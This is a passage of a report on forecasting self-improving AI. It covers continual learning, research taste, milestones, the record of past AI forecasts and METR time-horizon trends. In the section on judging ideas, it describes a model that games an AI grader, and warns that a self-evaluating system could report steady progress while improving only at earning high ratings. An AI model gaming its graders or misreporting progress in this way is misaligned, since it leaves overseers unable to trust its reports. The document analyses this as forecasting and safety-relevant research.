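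People learn quickly from little experience. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida license test. Waymo's driving AI has traveled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes strange mistakes. Research may depend even more than driving on learning from little experience. Someone who has worked on a problem for a year remembers which approaches failed and why, and much of that knowledge never appears in a paper. If AI can't accumulate such knowledge, it might do well on any single task and still be unable to run a research program.

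The main reply is that models with fixed weights keep getting better at longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Companies also train new models frequently, so they can use lessons from one model's work to train the next, even if neither model learns on the job. But someone still has to choose which lessons to include, and eight-hour tasks are too short for a year's experience to matter much.

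A direct test would be to give one AI system twenty related projects in an unfamiliar area of research, without anyone retraining it between projects. A good new employee would be noticeably faster and more accurate by the twentieth. If the AI could keep notes but improved much less than a person would, that would support the view that an insight is missing. If it improved as much as a person, continual learning would no longer be a good candidate for the missing insight, whether or not the AI's weights had changed.

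If an insight is missing, it may be found soon. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes unconfirmed reports that SSI has a model that updates its weights as it reads. If the reports are true and a jump in ability follows, researchers who think an insight is missing will have been right, but without the long wait that people often associate with their view.

### Choosing what to work on

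In 15 of the 25 interviews, participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others research taste. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their training data. Even experts with decades of experience have trouble picking out the valuable ideas.

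In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe testing something close to taste at METR. They asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of METR's work. METR's employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but the first is real research work, and it was judged by the people who would have used the results.

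One reply is that AI can make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, built a system in which an AI agent changes training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process. This is a small version of the search that the professor in Field's study described.

The argument from taste is weak when experiments are cheap, because an AI can make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. It is much stronger when experiments are expensive. Suppose that one in 10 of an expert's ideas succeeds and one in 100 of an AI's. If each experiment costs $10, a success costs the expert $100 and the AI $1,000, a difference that hardly matters to a large company. At $1 million per experiment, a success costs the expert $10 million and the AI $100 million. Researchers can test many ideas about training only in large, expensive runs, and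 participants in 11 interviews named computing power as a possible limit.

Researchers could compare research taste directly by asking people and AI systems to rank the same proposed experiments, then running them all. The experiments should come from an area too new to appear in the models' training data. A researcher at a large technology company told Field and colleagues that steady improvement on such a benchmark would be a sign that an intelligence explosion was getting closer. Results from large training runs would be the most informative, because AI can't make up for bad choices there with more attempts.

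### Ideas that change the field

Someone could be excellent at judging existing ideas and never invent the Transformer. Field says researchers disagree about whether such paradigm-shifting ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already produce. If they differ in kind, more of the current kind of training won't be enough. There are few examples of such ideas to learn from, and even the people who produce them often can't tell in advance that they will be important.

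Company researchers have heard similar arguments before. One said that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and how the objections of the time "just turned out to be false". This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do. It is weaker evidence that no obstacle remains, because researchers would naturally overcome the easier ones first.

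The PhD student who doubted that models could have such ideas also suggested a test. An AI system would have to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. Making the main training run considerably more efficient would be another milestone. Despite these doubts, the student expected such a result within one or two years, by about September 2027.

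### Judging ideas without an answer key

Two participants argued that AI can easily generate thousands of hypotheses but can't reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

The reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can score each attempt automatically, by running code or checking an answer. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes Karpathy's view that tasks are easier to automate when their results are easier to verify. It also mentions a rumored "universal verifier" from OpenAI that would extend this training to every subject, though OpenAI had released nothing of the kind when Karpathy made the point. A new research direction is hard to score this way because its value may not be clear for years.

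In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most evaluations of progress toward self-improvement measure the kind of task AI is best at. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they don't dismiss self-improvement.

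Those rejections are evidence of a gap, but one round of results can't show that the gap is growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence that it is. It compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's data on real research tasks, and finds that the length of tasks AI completes at 80% success grew much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks between June and October 2026. But real work is messy in many ways besides being hard to verify. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap can still grow if they improve faster on verifiable tasks.

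Verifiability doesn't fully explain where AI succeeds. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. People can run and test code, so on Karpathy's account one might have expected a higher success rate on the coding tasks.

The best reply to the validation argument is that AI research is easier to check than most research. Field points out that code either works or doesn't, and that AI engineers are better placed to judge AI research than poetry. A new training method produces a model, and researchers can measure how good it is. A company researcher said the threshold to watch was a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had lacked until recently. The researcher expected that human time would no longer limit progress past that point.

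But a measurement can reward the wrong thing. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. A system that used such a grader to judge its own research could report steady progress while its successors got better only at earning high ratings.

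Researchers could settle this by testing whether training on checkable tasks also improves judgment on uncheckable ones. METR could repeat its test-design task with each new generation of models and mix in designs by people, without telling the judges which are which. If the models' designs became useful as their mathematics and coding improved, people who trust trends would have their strongest evidence yet. If several generations improved greatly at mathematics but still produced no useful designs, it would be hard to argue that the same training will eventually produce good judgment.

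### What AI mathematics shows

Rodriguez notes that in 2026 AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. OpenAI's models also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Cheeky Pint discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can't have new ideas. Generations of experts had tried the known approaches to these problems, so a solution had to contain something they had missed. The models may have only combined existing techniques in a new way, but so does a lot of human work that we count as new. The Transformer, for example, was built around attention, which researchers were already using in other networks.

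The same results are much weaker evidence about judgment. Mathematicians had chosen the problems and stated them exactly, often long before, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth proving. Every step of a proof can be checked, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works, and each failure uses far less computing power than a failed training run. The proofs are also weak evidence about continual learning, since a model can solve a hard problem without remembering it afterward.

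How much a skeptic should change their mind depends on what they were skeptical about. Suppose someone in 2025 thought there was a 20% chance of such proofs by the end of 2026 if models could have new ideas, and a 2% chance if they couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so if they started at even odds, they should now be about 91% confident that models can have new ideas. Someone who thought the real obstacle was telling good ideas from bad without an answer key would have expected models to succeed early in mathematics anyway, so their ratio is close to 1 and the proofs should barely change their view.

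The two abilities can differ widely within a single model. Mowshowitz found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, in The Indian Express, gives an older example. When an engineer told several chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

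### Whether prominent skeptics have changed their minds

LeCun does not appear to have changed his mind. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that scaling language models alone would not produce human-level AI. His alternative is a world model, a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can then predict the effects of its actions. While language models predict the next piece of text, LeCun's design compresses what it observes into a more abstract form, without unneeded detail, and makes its predictions in that form. A robot running one version of it learned to move objects it had not seen before. That is still a long way from automating AI research, and Transformer describes several of the alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical.

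Sutskever still holds that progress now depends on new ideas. But when Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, he said the company had research worth scaling up, which suggests he thinks it has found at least one of the ideas it was looking for. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), the deal should increase SSI's capacity to train models tenfold. Scaling up is consistent with his earlier position, since he never said that computing power had stopped mattering.

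The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, accepts that AI has become much better at coding. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he attributes much of the recent improvement to tools that run code and check results, and sees this as support for combining neural networks with rule-based software. He may be right about the cause, but if companies can add such tools through ordinary engineering, the need for them did not interrupt progress.

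In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. Mowshowitz lists him among the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Patel then hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert at over 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, even though his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

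### The milestones that participants named

Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds or signal that progress was about to speed up. Coding ability came up most often, followed by demonstrations that AI could do some piece of research by itself. More than a year later, AI has passed some of the milestones:

| Milestone | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top results in international mathematics and programming olympiads | Passed in summer 2025 |
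| 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a standard AI software library | Passed for practical purposes; models can restructure entire codebases |
| An AI system that trains a model by itself | Passed in simple form by Karpathy's system; one participant had specified a model with seven billion weights |
| A 40-hour time horizon | Close; Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours at 50% success |
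| AI that makes researchers ten times as productive | Unclear; Anthropic staff reported about 12 times, but the company's progress only about doubled |
| Companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use | Partly; Anthropic was using three unreleased models during METR's visit |
| A new training method that AI invents and shows to work at scale | Not passed |
| Good judgment of research ideas in an unfamiliar area | Not passed |
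| Similar ability across different kinds of work | Not passed |
| Human researchers no longer needed | Not passed; OpenAI describes people as still central |

Field lists the mathematics olympiad among the milestones passed since the interviews, but a company researcher was already citing AI's olympiad results in those interviews. The same researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, at roughly four months each, which implied AI would reach it in spring 2027. AI is ahead of that schedule, although METR has since changed its set of tasks.

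The tenfold milestone depends on what one measures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and that METR considered it very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers. Making one person faster also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, because that person may still have to wait for computing power or for a training run to finish.

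Internal use is also ambiguous evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Every company uses its models internally for a while before releasing them, and OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months to test it. The participant who proposed this milestone was thinking of companies that keep very advanced systems to themselves, so a delay of a few months isn't strong evidence.

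The milestones that AI has clearly passed involve work with checkable results. Researchers on both sides expected progress there, so passing them does little to settle the dispute. An AI-invented training method that works at scale would do more to settle it. Inventing one would require a new idea and the judgment to pursue it, and researchers who think an insight is missing would not expect that from models trained with current methods.

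Participants also thought milestones were hard to choose. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it tracks the intelligence explosion people worry about. The researcher was discussing thresholds that should trigger government action, but the olympiads illustrate the same problem. Anyone could check whether AI had won a gold medal, but when it did, people still disagreed about what that meant for AI research.

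## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score today's forecasts of self-improving AI, but some earlier forecasts about AI can be checked against what happened. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the famous early predictions were far too optimistic. Since 2022, several groups have recorded near-term forecasts precisely enough to score, and these have mostly been too cautious.

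### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his most quoted prediction, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who found the original sources of many such statements for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged this one milder in context. Simon went on to list work that people would still do, such as operating earth-moving equipment and solving some kinds of problems, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

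Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky said the reporter had made up the quote. The article does contain at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

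I. J. Good's predictions are the most relevant because he put dates on the intelligence explosion itself. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and even the end of his last range, 2004, passed more than two decades ago.

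Most of their colleagues were less confident. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of those who answered expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022, and they were right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also finds Michie's respondents more pessimistic than the people who made the famous early predictions. People remember bold predictions, so the well-known failures make early researchers as a whole look worse at forecasting than they were.

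By 1977, John McCarthy, who had helped found the field with Minsky and Simon, thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He told a reporter that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and five to 500 years. That forecast has held up, but a range so wide is almost impossible to get wrong and doesn't help anyone decide which decade to plan for.

### Always about twenty years away

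*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. It used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the year by which the author saw a 50% chance if one was given, and the median answer if the source reported several experts.

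The joke was partly true, since 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 33 they attributed to non-experts, 13 (39%) did the same, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

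Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

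Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working explicitly on general AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of cases, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The clustering therefore remained mainly among people with a special interest in human-level AI. The data are limited, however. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, one tight-knit group of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

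Clustering doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. Suppose someone thinks AI needs a missing idea and that each year brings a 3.4% chance of finding it. This chance per year is called a hazard rate. The probability of still waiting after 20 years is

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50,

so this person will honestly say "twenty years" every year until the idea arrives. But they should also learn from the wait. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without success is only one in eight, so someone who had held this view since the 1950s should have lowered the rate by 2012.

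Large surveys show a similar drift. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people gave a median date of 2040, about 27 years ahead, for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047, which was 24 years ahead, though it used a much stricter definition.

Müller and Bostrom also asked experts which research approaches would contribute most. The experts chose cognitive science most often (48%), ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Progress since then has come largely from neural networks trained on large datasets with faster hardware, so the experts picked the method less well than one might hope. A third of them chose methods "currently completely unknown". Whether they were right depends on whether the Transformer,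 introduced in 2017, counts as a new method or as another neural network.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind" from "insight", a distinction close to the one between the trend view and the insight view. Grind is hard work and money, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then been open for 153 years. Nobody knew how to estimate when a proof would come, and they took the problem's age as a hint that one wasn't close. Mathematicians have had a proof, found with AI, since November 2026. If self-improving AI needs an insight, its arrival is hard to predict but could still be soon.

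### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a stricter test than a collection of old quotations, because participants committed themselves to numbers. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

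| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On an average question, the experts gave the actual outcome about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Whatever made language models better at mathematics probably helped on most of the four questions, so the results count as evidence much closer to one independent result than to four. Multiplying the four ratios together, which favors the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence for them.

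The experts' advantage over the superforecasters didn't extend beyond AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who study a technology may expect more of it, which would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on carbon capture.

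The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. People err in different directions, so pooling their answers partly cancels their errors, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. This favors extending trends, at least for questions that resolve within three years. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

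AI also seems to be harder to forecast than most subjects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Metaculus's forecasts on these scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 on all its resolved questions of the same numerical type, where a higher score is better. About 70% of the AI forecasts still did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

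### Misses since 2025

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, has repeated the tournament's mistake. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's post noted that there were only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still off by almost five years, but on a test that small, one or two problems can change the score by as much as the panel expected it to rise over several years.

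The panel's forecasts for time horizons went out of date even sooner. The median expert expected a horizon of 3.4 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured one close to that before the Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting answers in May. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours isn't directly comparable, because it is for 50% success on a new set of tasks, but the final number for 2026 will probably be well above the forecast. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that the blogger's own mid-January forecast of time horizons already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

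The largest miss was in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. AI met that condition in 2026. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

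Some forecasts of AI progress have been close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter, made for the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was optimistic about the speed of progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench's research engineering tasks (1.1 forecast, 1.13 achieved) and on the mathematics test FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). It was too low on a cybersecurity test and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs.

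The survey's forecasters were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised even the faster extrapolations to only about $19 billion.

### A scenario graded and a goal declared met

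The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI might take over AI research. It compares how long real progress takes with how long the scenario allowed. If an increase in a score was due to take 12 months and took 16, progress is running at 75% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 the project put the overall figure at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

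The scenario's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", a prediction the group reasonably considers a success. The scenario was also close in placing China's best models about six months behind the leading American ones; the group's latest estimate is seven months. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this has not happened. The group considers its biggest error to be the forecast that public attention would rise, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The group also now thinks AI was speeding up research less at the scenario's start than it had believed.

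The group that wrote the scenario also assigned these grades, and it dropped some older predictions from the latest evaluation. A harder problem is that the scenario's most distinctive claims can't be checked yet, because they describe explosive progress after late 2026. Until then, the scenario describes fast but fairly ordinary progress, which a forecaster could have predicted by extending trends. Its being close to schedule so far is good evidence that the group understands the trends, but much weaker evidence that the group is right about the feedback loop.

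Unlike Good's dates, the group's have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By December 2025, his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032. In August 2026, the group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier. We would expect people who respond to evidence to revise their forecasts often, but changes of two years or more in well under a year also suggest that readers shouldn't attach much importance to the exact date in any one update.

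OpenAI set itself two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had met the first. Outsiders can't score this as they would a tournament question, because OpenAI both defined "intern" and judged whether it had built one. By its own estimate, its agents failed about two-thirds of four- to eight-hour research tasks in October. An assistant with that record might still be useful, but some readers of the goal would not consider it met.

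Company leaders have made better forecasts than their reputation suggests. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. OpenAI's second goal is about 15 months away, so allowing one to three times as long would put it between March 2028 and September 2030. But Todd's rule comes from short-range promises about products and skills, and it may not apply to an automated researcher.

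### When expertise makes forecasts better

Armstrong and Sotala summarize psychological research by James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts do well when a task repeats, follows predictable patterns and can be broken into parts. Fast, clear feedback matters most, because experts who learn years later, or never, whether a guess was right mostly can't improve. Philip Tetlock, whose research on political forecasting led to the idea of superforecasters, found that experts also do better when they stay close to the evidence and don't hold rigidly to one theory.

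AI researchers get good feedback on some predictions. An engineer who predicts that a change will improve a small training run may know within days whether it did. Someone who forecasts next year's test scores has to wait a year, but can then try again. Only people who named a date that has since passed have received feedback on forecasts of when AI research would become fully automated. A researcher's skill at predicting the results of small training runs is therefore rather weak evidence that they can predict when full automation will arrive.

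Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That skill may not extend to forecasts of self-improving AI, many of which are for decades ahead.

AI forecasting systems get more feedback than any person could. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it to predict what happened next, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. This may help explain why the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024, and the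 institute planned to collect new ones. A more important limitation for this report is that developers can't test systems on past intelligence explosions, because there haven't been any.

Forecasters can partly make up for the lack of feedback by breaking a distant question into ones that can be answered sooner. A forecaster might claim that self-improvement requires a certain speedup in coding, and that the speedup should double every few months. They can find out fairly soon whether the doubling claim is wrong, but how much speedup is required remains a judgment.

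### Whether the misses justify earlier dates

Almost everyone who underestimated AI test scores now has to decide whether to expect self-improving AI sooner as well. That depends on why they expected it to arrive late.

A forecaster in late 2025 might have expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030 and to become self-improving in 2045. AI reached that score almost five years early. If the forecaster had reasoned that self-improvement would follow 15 years after AI reached that level of coding, the date should move to about 2040 or 2041. If the 15 years were the time needed to find a missing idea, and coding skill doesn't help to find it, the date should hardly move. If the forecaster decides that the test was easier than it had looked, the expected wait after that score should grow, which could cancel the whole shift.

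Some early AI researchers believed that a machine could play great chess only if it had the core of human intelligence. Chess programs eventually became much better than any person at the game, but could do almost nothing else. The comparison with 2025 is far from exact, because that year's programming and mathematics tests cover much more than chess, and the models that pass them can do many other things too. But chess shows why, when AI passes a test earlier than forecast, people may revise their view of what the test measures more than their forecast of when self-improving AI will arrive.

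In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that test scores don't separate the two groups well. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as examples of people who disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about what the scores mean. It also points out that RE-Bench's tasks are clean and give quick feedback, unlike research inside a codebase of millions of lines. The tournament also found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks.

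The forecasters' underestimate of AI revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers pay for useful products rather than high test scores. It suggests that AI has become useful faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. Still, companies can sell a lot of coding help without having a system that chooses good experiments.

The misses are therefore a fairly good reason to expect the Automated Coder earlier, since forecasters underestimated AI at skills very close to those that define it. They are a weaker reason to expect full automation of research earlier, and a still weaker reason to expect an earlier intelligence explosion, which also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The next error may not be in the same direction as the last. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had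 learned from the field's earlier optimism. That caution made their forecasts more accurate for decades, but in the 2020s the same kind of caution led forecasters to underestimate AI.

Some forecasts of more relevant quantities can soon be checked. At the start of 2029, METR can score the forecasts of a threefold acceleration from its pilot. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

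## Dating self-improvement by extending trends

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending a trend, a forecaster needs a measure that rises steadily and a guess at the level an Automated Coder would reach on it. Most benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon get close to the maximum score. METR's time horizon has no maximum, and it is measured in hours of human work, which are easy to understand.

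### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method and reanalyzes the data. The version METR introduced in early 2026 has 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure.

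An AI model then attempts each task several times without help. METR ignores how long the model takes and records only whether it succeeds. It fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. At 80% success the left side equals log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β.

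The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and that nobody has data for 95%. If the fitted curve held at 95%, those two figures would imply a horizon of about half an hour.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The curve-fitting doesn't use the dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown this way. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, longer tasks.

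### Why a horizon does not fix a date

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 22 months, or by about the autumn of 2028. But an Automated Coder might need a longer or shorter horizon than that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his assumption about the 80% horizon it would need from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

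The required horizon might even be infinite. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, but someone who can do a ten-minute task may be unable to do a ten-hour one. If AI is similar, each doubling should be easier than the last, and horizons will grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a working year in 17 months and a working century in 27. With a constant doubling time, these would take 22 and 46 months. Models would also pass every finite horizon within 36 months if doubling times shrink this way. Constant and shrinking doubling times are hard to tell apart over the next few doublings, but they give very different dates for a distant milestone.

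The past trend doesn't show which assumption is right. Estimates of the doubling time have fallen, which could mean that growth is accelerating smoothly or that it sped up once, around 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend fitted across the easier range may exaggerate how fast ability was growing at the time.

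Time horizons also leave out cost. In July 2026, METR tried to measure how much it would cost an AI and a person to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, in which six models tried to speed up training in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup. The two best models achieved 1% and 1.5%, about what a person would get from two or three days' work. They were cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300 at most. A model might therefore finish a two-day task and still be a poor replacement for a researcher on a long project, though newer models may do better.

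### A simple model based on uplift

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a model with three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder.

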